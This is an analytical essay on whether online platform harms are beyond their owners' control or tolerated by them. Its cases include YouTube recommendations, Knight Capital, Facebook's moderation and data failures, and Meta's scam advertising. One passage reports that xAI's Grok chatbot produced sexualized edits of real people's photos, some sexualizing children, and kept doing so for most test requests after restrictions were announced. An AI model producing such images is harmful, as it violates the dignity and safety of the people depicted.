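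It is uncertain how much difference all this would have made. Speeches, sermons and messages passed by Bluetooth also spread hatred of the Rohingya, and the army, which ran covert propaganda pages, would have adapted to more moderators. Harari describes algorithms deciding by themselves to spread hatred, which leaves out the company's understaffing. A company with 720 moderators might still have failed to stop a determined military, but its attempt would have produced evidence about what was possible.

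### YouTube in 2019 and Grok in 2026

In January 2019, after a year of criticism over conspiracy videos, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It left the videos up. Human evaluators judged samples, and YouTube trained a program on their judgments to assess the rest. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

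Outsiders could check part of this. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid repeatedly collected the videos that YouTube suggested after clips from more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and used their own program to identify conspiracy theories. Such recommendations were about 40% less common in early 2020 than at the time of the announcement, though they had been rarer still in the middle of 2019. Some theories, such as the flat earth, had almost disappeared, but others, including claims that aliens built the pyramids, were still common.

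The two percentages don't contradict each other, because YouTube counted viewing time and the audit counted recommendations. The audit also used accounts without a viewing history, so it can't show what a habitual viewer of conspiracy videos saw. YouTube did fairly well on this test of control. It substantially reduced the harm within months while keeping its recommendations, so it had a targeted measure available. The uneven results by topic suggest that it acted more strongly against some theories than others. The House staff draft treats YouTube's reported reduction only as a claim. It also stresses that YouTube left the videos up and so remained a store of false election claims that people could post elsewhere.

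The scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, moved much faster. Around the start of January 2026, users of X, which Musk also controls, were asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and some of the resulting images sexualized children. On January 9 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, but they could still make the same images, and the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On January 14 X said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers, and that it would block such images of real people wherever they were illegal.

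Reuters then had nine reporters test the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In some requests, they told it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. With so few requests, chance alone could produce that drop. The pressure did reduce the flood of images on X's public pages, but people who asked the chatbot privately could usually still get them.

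### What a rival managed

Reuters also put the same or similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. This makes it difficult for xAI to argue that nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from undressing people. If a rival with similar technology has stopped a harm, a method exists, and the question is why the owner didn't adopt it. The rival chatbots may also have refused some harmless requests, but if xAI allowed the harm to avoid such refusals, it chose not to prevent it.

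On November 6, 2020, three days after the election, Twitter permanently blocked the phrase "Stop the Steal" from its search results. Facebook restricted it in its main search that month but left it in the search for groups, where the movement was growing, until January 8. Blocking a phrase is one of the simplest controls a platform has, and Facebook had already done it elsewhere on its site. YouTube didn't ban claims of widespread election fraud until December 9, and it exempted videos that were already up.

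One measure doesn't make one owner better than another in general. Twitter's managers rejected a policy against coded calls for violence that their safety staff had proposed, and both companies feared reprisals from politicians on the right, so the failures they share are weak evidence of what either could do. A comparison is most informative when the owners have similar tools but different incentives, like a car company that must meet a standard in one country and a competitor that doesn't have to.

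The comparison is also weaker when users can move between platforms. After Reddit restricted a large pro-Trump forum, its members built their own site, TheDonald.win, where users later discussed constructing a gallows at the Capitol. Reddit's record improved partly because the problem moved to another site. Counting only Reddit's posts therefore overestimates what stricter rules achieved for the public, although the count still shows that Reddit could control its own platform.

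### When pressure produces the method

A harm may fall under pressure because the owner has invented a new way to reduce it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is the standard example. It required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in new cars' exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount a year later. Nobody then had a device that could do this reliably in an ordinary car. Congress set the standard anyway to force the industry to develop one, an approach lawyers call technology-forcing regulation.

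The manufacturers said the deadline was impossible, and they were partly right. The government postponed it several times. But most new American cars had catalytic converters in the 1975 model year, and the industry met the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide around 1980 and 1981. It did not meet the nitrogen oxide limit until the 1990s. Lead ruins a catalyst, so the converters also depended on oil companies selling unleaded gasoline, which the carmakers could not have arranged alone.

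Pressure on an owner can lower the cost of a fix as well as raise the value of making it. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose a fix costs 500 when a scandal raises $v$ to 100, and the owner then spends three years on research that cuts the cost to 80. The harm stops with $v$ at 100, but the usual inference that $c$ was below 100 all along is wrong. Someone who looked only at the outcome might make the same mistake about Detroit and conclude that it could have built clean cars in 1965 and chose not to.

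Timing helps distinguish harms a company tolerated from harms it couldn't control. Facebook raised the weight on news quality in days, which is too little time to have invented a new method. Its Burmese detection program took most of a year, and YouTube's new recommendations needed months of human ratings, so in those cases it matters what the company had already built when the pressure began. An unused prototype suggests the company had chosen to tolerate the harm, as does a method other firms were already using.

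The carmakers' history also shows that even a slow response doesn't fully excuse the owner. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. If the accusation was true, they had no working device in 1970 partly because they had agreed not to compete to build one. The same doubt applies to any platform that says it lacked a tool after years of assigning nobody to make one.

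## Recognize genuine inability

Sometimes a platform's behavior hurts its owner, who tries hard to stop it and still fails. These cases are uncommon in the platform record because most harms reported in newspapers affect users while the owner keeps making money. But only these cases count as a loss of control, and a few signs help identify them.

The most useful sign of genuine inability is that the harm falls on the platform's owner, since greed then can't explain why it continues. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021), in *Automated Trouble*, similarly define an algorithmic error as an outcome at odds with the rules, policy or intention of the algorithm's proprietor. For example, a filter can follow its instructions and still delete a photograph of a nude statue that the company's policy permits.

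A company's effort to fix the problem is another sign of genuine inability, and it counts for more when it is large and begins before journalists or regulators get involved. Repairs that fail or make the problem worse are harder to fake than announcements. When the inability is real, staff also often can't explain to one another why the system behaves as it does. Any of these signs can mislead if taken alone. For example, engineers who say "we don't know how it works" in an emergency meeting may be honest, but a witness may say it in a deposition because it is convenient.

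### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The clearest case comes from the stock market. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and Knight itself bore the loss. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

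Knight's router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on-off flag to activate it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth.

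When the market opened, orders carrying the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router had run.

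Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made the problem worse, because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Somebody at Knight could in principle have disconnected the router, and a day without it would surely have cost less than $460 million. But the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and no automatic limit that would shut it off. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from, so they didn't know which system to switch off. The monitoring tool sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

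So the behavior was uncontrollable for 45 minutes but controllable by the end of the morning. A harm that does its damage in under an hour can be too fast for an owner who could easily have controlled it in a day. None of the platform scandals described so far moved that fast.

### Facebook's ranking fault and its vaccine campaign

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, but it was distributing them instead, raising their views by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. According to *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report obtained by The Verge, the surge faded after a few weeks and then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.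 During that time the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had just promised to stop recommending. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years.

The company ranked the incident one step below its most serious level. The on-and-off pattern doesn't look like a policy either, since an owner who secretly wanted more views of bad posts would be unlikely to choose a fault that came and went. Meta's spokesman Joe Osborne described five episodes that coincided with "small, temporary increases" in internal metrics, which is consistent with a 30% rise if posts from repeat offenders made up a small part of the feed. This case is less clear than Knight's because Facebook's loss was mainly one of reputation.

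The headline of Carpenter's (2022) *Fortune* column, *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, is overstated. Facebook's engineers found the fault, though it took them about five months. During that time the company had lost control of one function without knowing why, and by its own account it then regained it. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a large system and asked how outsiders would know about them.

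Facebook's effort to promote Covid-19 vaccination is more often cited as proof that the company can't steer its platform. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he wanted to help 50 million people get vaccinated. *How Facebook's Algorithm Thwarted Its CEO's Desire To Promote Covid Vaccination* (Low, 2021) reposts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of internal documents, which describe the vaccine rollout as "a top company priority". A memo from the weeks before the announcement estimated that 41% of comments on English-language posts about vaccines risked discouraging vaccination, and that users saw comments on such posts 775 million times a day. Another researcher read 110 comments and judged about two-thirds of them hostile. A sample that small has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the researchers probably used different criteria, but they all found many hostile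 or discouraging comments.

Facebook had software to detect hostile posts about vaccines, but it wasn't built to work on comments. Two data scientists improvised a rough method by late February, and one of them wrote that detection was "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere." The software also made mistakes on posts. It misidentified a post calling the vaccines experimental as Romanian and so didn't demote it, and the post got three million views.

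This was a genuine inability, since nobody at Facebook could reliably tell a hostile comment from a worried question. But the same leak contains less flattering documents. WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press story, describes a test on more than 6,000 users in four countries. When Facebook ranked the vaccine posts they saw by trustworthiness instead of popularity, they saw nearly 12% less content with debunked claims and 8% more from health authorities. "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" an employee asked. Facebook shelved some of the suggestions and waited about a month to adopt others. It says it needed time to consider them. In early March a researcher also proposed disabling comments on vaccine posts until the software improved, but Facebook did not adopt the proposal.

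Facebook later took other steps that needed no new software. At the end of March it let people turn off comments on their own public posts. Around the start of April it cut the number of comments one person could make on health authorities' posts from 300 an hour to 13. The old limit allowed a comment every twelve seconds, so it can't have restrained many people. Nothing in the documents suggests that the lower limit would have been technically harder to set in January.

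In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied that vaccine hesitancy among the site's American users had fallen by about half since January, and that health organizations kept posting because their own measurements showed that the posts worked. He has a point about the campaign as a whole. But hesitancy would probably have fallen anyway as millions of people got the vaccine without harm, and the drop is not evidence of whether Facebook could control its comments.

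The campaign is therefore a mixed case. That spring, Facebook had no way to remove hostile comments while leaving the rest, and it could not have produced one at once. It did have a blunter measure, which would have removed some discussion of one subject. Facebook declined to use it, and so for those weeks tolerated what it would have removed. The *Journal* also reported that some participants at a leaders' gathering that September felt that "We created the machine and we can't control the machine." This is much weaker evidence than the memos, because the line comes from an unnamed person's account of the mood and Facebook disputed it.

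### Copies of the Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and none of them reported it. According to Facebook's timeline, described in Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*, the first report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended. Rosen (2019) recounts in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook removed the original within minutes of hearing from the police. By then about 4,000 people had viewed it, and someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

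Over the next 24 hours people tried to upload the video about 1.5 million times. Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies before anyone saw them by using a "hash", a short code computed from a video that lets software recognize visually similar files. Roughly 300,000 got through, and Facebook removed them afterwards. Screen recordings alter the picture, and Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) says they were harder to detect, so the company began matching the sound as well. It shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies. A year later the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found copies on the site, after Facebook had removed some 4.5 million items connected with the attack.

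Facebook had no obvious gain from this video, and its staff worked to stop it from the first hour. The company still missed one copy in five. The video was uncontrollable if stopping it means allowing zero copies, but Facebook controlled it on the first day if stopping it means that most attempts to upload it fail. The company could also have suspended all video uploads for a day, though few people would call it negligent for not doing so.

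The live broadcast was harder to catch than the copies because matching works only on material that somebody has already identified. To catch the original, software would have had to distinguish new footage of a massacre from a large number of harmless broadcasts of first-person shooter games.

### Data that nobody could trace

The cases so far involved problems with what users saw. In a 2021 internal paper, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team acknowledged a problem with how the company handled data. They wrote that it lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data" and so couldn't confidently promise not to use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to collect personal data for specified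 purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. Vice, which published the paper in April 2022, also reported Facebook's response that it had extensive processes to comply with privacy law and that the paper didn't describe them.

A court heard something similar in March 2022, when an expert appointed by the judge asked what personal data some 55 Facebook subsystems might hold. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, answered that he didn't believe any single person could say. The Intercept (2022) quotes him explaining that Facebook's engineers seldom write documentation and that the code is often "its own design document". In *Facebook Has No Idea What Data It Has*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022) concluded from reports of this testimony that no humans understand these systems anymore, and presented this as unsurprising. That goes beyond what Zarashaw said, since he thought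 a large team could work out the answer.

The testimony also calls for care because Facebook was resisting a demand for data in that lawsuit. MediaPost's *Facebook Hit With $1 Million Fine For Misconduct In Litigation* reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, later found "a sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" by the company and its law firm to obstruct the plaintiffs. A former employee told Vice that the disorder gave Facebook legal cover, because it could plausibly claim not to know what data it had. The 2021 paper is better evidence than the testimony because it was written for colleagues and harmed the company when it became public.

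Meta's next steps show how hard the problem was. Meta (2025) describes a system that traces data from where a user enters it to everywhere it ends up. One part reads code to work out where data could go. Another samples real traffic and compares what enters a program with what leaves it. If a user of Facebook's dating service gives "Buddhist" as a religion and the same word turns up in a log, the match is nearly certain. If a list of two religions enters a program and only the number 2 comes out, the comparison finds nothing, and a person has to look. Before any of this could work, Meta had to spend several years listing and labeling millions of tables, programs and models. In a further post in July 2025, Meta (2025) said that Policy Zones, the tool that enforces the limits on use, was working at scale in its batch processing systems. An engineer on the project also gave a talk about the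 earlier versions that had failed (Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*).

The failed versions and years of work suggest that Facebook's inability in 2021 was real. The work eventually succeeded, which suggests that the inability was temporary and that Facebook could have ended it earlier by starting earlier.

### What detection can't do

Several of these failures involved detection, which is difficult partly because of arithmetic and would still be difficult if every employee had the best intentions.

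Suppose that a platform receives 1 billion posts a day and that 1 in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 1 million harmful posts and 999 million innocent ones. A program gives each post a score for how harmful it looks, and the platform removes every post above a threshold. With invented but not unreasonable error rates, the choices look like this:

| Threshold | Share of harmful posts caught | Share of innocent posts removed | Harmful posts removed | Innocent posts removed |
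|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 700,000 | 1 million |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 900,000 | 10 million |
| Very low | 97% | 5% | 970,000 | 50 million |

The low threshold looks excellent on paper, since the program catches nine harmful posts in ten and wrongs only one innocent post in a hundred. Yet more than nine in ten of the posts it removes are innocent. If $b$ is the share of all posts that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful posts that the program catches and $f$ the share of innocent posts that it removes by mistake, then the share of removals that are correct is

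$$\frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%.$$

This gets worse as the harm gets rarer. Each step down in threshold also flags more innocent posts for every additional harmful post it catches. Going from the very high threshold to the high one flags 3, the next step flags 45, and the last flags more than 570.

With this program, an owner can catch 90% of the harmful posts or remove no more than 1 million innocent ones, but can't do both. That is a precise sense in which a harm can be uncontrollable. Critics usually state only one of the two requirements, and companies under attack tend to mention the other.

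Spending more money does loosen the constraint. At the low threshold the program flags about 10.9 million posts a day. If a moderator can check 1,600 in a shift, about 6,800 moderators could check them all, at a cost of around $200 million a year if each is paid $30,000. They would make mistakes too, but far fewer than the program. So an owner who says the arithmetic keeps it from doing better should also say how many moderators it hired. Better software also helps by improving every row of the table, though opponents who adapt, as fraudsters do, make every row worse again.

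Google met an extreme version of the problem in 2015, when the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label. When *Wired* tested the app in early 2018, its search found many kinds of animal but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and *The New York Times* got similar results in 2023. This blunt measure had only a tiny downside and ended the harm within days, but it did not correct the underlying error.

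The record doesn't show whether Google could have taught its software the difference in those eight years. Suppose that a greatly improved program made this mistake once in 10 million photographs of people. Over a billion photographs it would insult 100 people, any of whom could cause another scandal, and the benefit would be that users could search for gorillas. So Google had little reason to try to fix the error, or to release a better model if it had one.

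### Masnick's theorem

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued in 2019 that moderating content at scale is impossible to do well. He half-jokingly called this his impossibility theorem, after the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranked voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

Masnick gives three reasons. First, people whose posts a platform removes will usually think the decision wrong, so moderation always produces angry users. Second, the decisions are subjective, because they depend on context and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the lines. Third, platforms make so many decisions that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Facebook's users were uploading about 350 million photographs a day, so a platform that judged 99.9% of them correctly would still get 350,000 wrong every day. Anyone who wants to embarrass the company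 can pick out a few of those mistakes.

The argument about numbers is sound, and it should make readers suspicious of any case that rests on a handful of outrageous examples. The argument about subjectivity explains why a company can't reach "the right level of moderation". But even if no company can moderate to everyone's satisfaction, an owner may still be able to make a particular harm much rarer. Masnick says that companies can do better and that his argument is no reason to give up. His argument also covers only judgments about individual posts. Companies could make teenagers' accounts private by default, or stop counting an angry reaction as five likes, without judging any posts. The difficulty of moderation therefore doesn't answer a complaint about an owner's defaults or ranking weights.

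### Are ranking systems beyond understanding?

Complexity is a more ambitious defense. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan calls social media platforms complex systems, meaning that the behavior of the whole arises from its parts in ways that are often unpredictable. Road traffic is the usual example, since adding a road can slow everybody down. On a platform, users and creators adapt to the algorithm, and the algorithm learns from what they do. American politicians became less civil after discovering that uncivil posts got more attention. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the algorithm or human nature is to blame for such results, because they are produced by the two together.

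He also has evidence that the outcomes are hard to predict. In a 2016 study of Twitter, the best model could explain no more than half of the variation in how often users retweeted a post, and it did hardly better than a model based only on who wrote the post. If nobody can predict which posts will spread, it is also impossible to predict exactly how a change to the ranking will affect what spreads.

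Engineers who have built recommendation systems tend to be impatient with this kind of talk. They describe the systems as fairly old-fashioned machine learning, in which people choose both the input signals and the formula that scores the posts. Teams test every adjustment on large numbers of users and regard a half-percent gain on a secondary measure as a big win. Some companies decline to promote certain categories of content, or aim to keep their customers for years rather than maximize the time they spend today. The people who run such a system find it nearly transparent, at least compared with a large language model.

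These two views conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan thinks the algorithms are simple to understand, and the engineers concede that the social side effects are hard to predict. Both imply that an owner understands its software well but understands the collective behavior of its users poorly. This distinction helps to classify a case. If the harm is a property of what the software selects, such as the share of recommended videos that promote a conspiracy theory, the owner can measure it, adjust the software and measure again, so complexity is a poor excuse. If the harm lies in how millions of people respond to one another, as when activists swarm the comments under a vaccine post, fixing one problem may cause another. Even then, complexity makes the result of a first attempt uncertain but doesn't stop the owner from trying again.

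### Inability that the owner brought about

The same strong objection applies to all of these cases: the owners were helpless on the day because of what they had done in earlier years. Knight left dead code on live servers for nine years and asked nobody to check the technician's work. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. Facebook grew for well over a decade without recording where its data went. Its researchers warned in 2018 and 2019 that comments were an important source of misinformation, but it had no tool for comments when the vaccines arrived. We usually hold drivers responsible for being too drunk to steer, even though they really can't steer.

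If every such case counted as tolerated, though, nothing would count as uncontrollable. Any failure looks preventable once we know how it happened, and every company lacks some protection that would have helped. We should judge each case by what the owner could reasonably have known and done at the time.

American negligence law has a rough formula for this, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose. Let $B$ be the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident it would prevent and $L$ the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

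$$B < P \times L.$$

If having a second technician check each release had cost Knight $50,000 a year, the check would have paid for itself by preventing one $460 million loss in 9,200 years. Knight couldn't have known the size of that loss beforehand. But in October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems used leftover test data to quote prices, and the check would have paid for itself by preventing one loss of that size in 150 years. The SEC found that after the 2011 incident Knight fixed the particular fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

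Knight was careless by Hand's formula, but that doesn't show that it tolerated the runaway trading. It would have borne nearly all of $L$ itself and saved next to nothing by leaving out the check, so it made a bad estimate. A platform that puts off hiring moderators or building a detector keeps the savings while other people bear most of the loss, so the omission can be good business. That is why we should be stricter with platforms that plead they lacked the tools.

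I would therefore call an inability tolerated from the date when the owner had a specific warning of this kind of harm, a known preparation would have reduced it, and the owner declined to prepare.

 

Facebook's missing tool for comments meets this test. Its researchers had named the problem two years earlier, and the company already had software for posts that it could have extended. Facebook's inability in early 2021 was genuine, but the company had been tolerating the risk of it since about 2019. The untraceable data meets the test in part. European law had required limits on the use of data since 2018, so Facebook had been warned. Any delay before it started the work counts as tolerance, but the years of failed versions that followed do not.

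The live broadcast from Christchurch comes closest to failing the test. A delay of a few minutes, like those television stations use, wouldn't have helped, because nobody reported the video until 29 minutes after it began. Facebook could have restricted who was allowed to broadcast, and critics can reasonably say that it opened the function to everyone too fast. But that restriction would have been a precaution against many possible abuses and would have burdened millions of harmless users, and it's uncertain whether it would have stopped this man.

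After a failure, when the owner knows exactly what tool it lacks, it needs a reasonable time to build it. The best guide to what is reasonable is how long the work took other companies, or the same company once it started in earnest. Facebook went from almost no detection of Burmese hate speech to a usable program in about a year. An owner that still claims the same inability several years later, on a problem of similar difficulty, has probably stopped trying, and from that point it is tolerating the harm again.

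## Classify a full case: scam advertising on Meta

Few platform harms have left as full a record as Meta's scam advertising. In late 2025 Reuters described internal documents in which Meta's staff estimated the harm's size, tested ways to reduce it and calculated what those measures would cost. The stories won a Pulitzer Prize and are reprinted in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* (Pulitzer Prizes). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says the documents give a selective view, but many record test results and decisions rather than opinions.

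### The harm and the level

The harm is paid ads on Meta's platforms that promote scams and banned goods, such as illegal online casinos. In late 2024 Meta projected that these ads would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Stone calls the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and says it counted many legitimate ads. He says Meta later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give.

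A narrower internal estimate covers only scam ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta showed users about 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly 4% of its revenue. Neither estimate includes unpaid scams such as fake dating profiles, which need a separate classification because Meta earns nothing directly from them.

The owner is Meta's senior management, including Mark Zuckerberg. The period runs from 2022, when staff were already noting a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, to the end of 2025.

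Nobody has agreed how much advertising fraud is acceptable, but halving it is a modest demand. Meta's roughly 3.5 billion daily users see 15 billion scam ads a day, or about four each, and halving them would leave about two. Meta's managers aimed for a smaller cut of 43% in three years, from the 10.1% share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Meta's lawyers argued that the company never promised "the impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content," according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Preventing all exposure is impossible, but that has no bearing on whether Meta could have halved the harm.

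### How Meta treated likely scammers

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, and the company banned advertisers only when the estimate reached 95%. This threshold implies a judgment about how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let $p$ be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, $F$ the damage from letting a fraudster advertise and $W$ the damage from banning an honest business. Banning does more good than harm when

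$$pF > (1-p)W, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{W}{F+W}.$$

A threshold of 95% is therefore right only if $W$ is 19 times $F$. That may have been true for Meta, since an honest advertiser is a long-term customer and a fraudster also pays for its ads. It is hard to believe that it was true for the public. In one case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud, who had found their victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

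Meta also had milder options than a ban, such as asking for proof of identity. If an identity check stops the fraudster and its burden on an honest business is a twentieth of $F$, the same formula gives a threshold of about 5% for requiring one.

In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids" for advertisers below the 95% line, which made suspected fraudsters pay more to win ad auctions. As a hypothetical example, if suspected scammers buy 100 ads at $10 each, Meta earns $1,000. If the penalty raises the price to $13 and they buy only 75, Meta earns $975. Users see 25% fewer scam ads, and Meta loses 2.5% of the revenue. Stone says the real tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which fits this pattern. The measure did some good, but Meta kept selling ads to advertisers it thought were probably criminals.

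Its rules on repeat offenders were also lenient. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone says the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager in charge wrote of "specific revenue guardrails". Even a hard limit would have been less strict than it looks, because when Meta removes a scam ad, the next bidder takes the space and the company loses only the difference in price. If the next bidder pays 90% as much, Meta could remove $1.35 billion in ads before losing $135 million. That is about 15% of what violating ads would have earned in those six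 months at the 2024 rate.

### China

China's government blocks Facebook at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to foreigners. These companies spent $18.4 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams and banned goods. A special team then cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a late-2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, started accepting new Chinese ad agencies again and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

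Enforcement must have caused most of the fall in the violating share from 19% to 9%. Honest retailers advertise more before Christmas, which also lowers the share, but for that to explain the whole fall, honest spending would have had to rise to 2.4 times its earlier level relative to violating spending.

Stone says the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg never ordered its disbanding but told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. Moving people to other work could explain why the team closed, but not why Meta lifted the freeze on agencies, which it did to "unlock" revenue, according to one document. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta reinstated about 4,000 smaller agencies. Their ads were worth $240 million a year, and about half of that came from ads that broke Meta's rules.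 Stone says Meta restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because of this misconduct.

In February 2025 managers gave up the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as everyone else's. Stone says they did this to focus on the most dangerous harms worldwide. That May, staff sampled 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month. Most of the spending came through Meta's protected agency partners. When someone asked whether Meta would punish those partners, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

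The Chinese episode is the best evidence of tolerance in the case, because Meta had a working method, used it and then stopped. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the world. Meta's figures imply that violating ads brought in about $13 billion of its $146 billion in revenue from outside China, or 9%. The crackdown therefore brought China's share down to the level of other countries. Nobody knows whether the same methods would have pushed that 9% much lower.

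### The price of verifying every advertiser

The main fix Meta declined was universal verification, which means checking every advertiser's identity before accepting its ads. Meta has done this for American political ads since 2018, so it had the basic method. Staff estimated that they could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks.

They put the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue, lost from advertisers who couldn't or wouldn't verify. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is $7.9 billion a year, so the first year would have cost up to $9.9 billion. That is a lot even for a company that planned to spend up to $72 billion in 2025 on data centers and other capital projects. Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. In the terms used earlier, $c$ was at most about 10 and $v$ about 1 (in billions of dollars), and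 both estimates came from the owner. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

The $7.9 billion overstates what Meta would have had to give up, though. It is an upper limit, and much of it would be money from fraud, which few people would excuse the company for wanting to keep.

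In late 2024, policy staff drew up a plan for Meta to verify all advertisers voluntarily, partly so that it could set its own terms before lawmakers did. They meant to announce the plan in the first half of 2025, but the company postponed and then canceled it. A document records that the leadership had changed its mind but gives no reason. Stone says that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside tools with more impact.

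### Taiwan's threat

Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan when it expected refusing to cost more than complying. In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta got extra time at its request but still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they demanded verification of all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then verified its advertisers ahead of the deadlines.

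The fines Meta paid were small. Taiwan fined it about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations, including NT$15 million (about $500,000) for failing to disclose who had paid for ads. The digital ministry cited a "major systematic oversight" in Meta's ad management when it imposed the NT$15 million fine (Taipei Times, 2025). The threat of a separate fine for each ad seems to have mattered more than these occasional penalties.

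Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said in a statement carried by Carrier Management that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating other people by 94% over a year. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Both sets of figures could be right because they measure different things.

- The ministry counted two kinds of scam, and Meta's tests covered scam ads in general. If the two kinds made up 30% of all scam ads and nothing else changed, a 95% fall in them would be a fall of about 29% overall.
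- Meta measured the immediate effect of verification. The ministry's figures cover a year in which Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own software and opened a portal for citizens to report them.
- The ministry gave no method of counting. If it counted the ads that citizens reported or its scanner caught, the number would also fall when fraudsters learned to avoid both.

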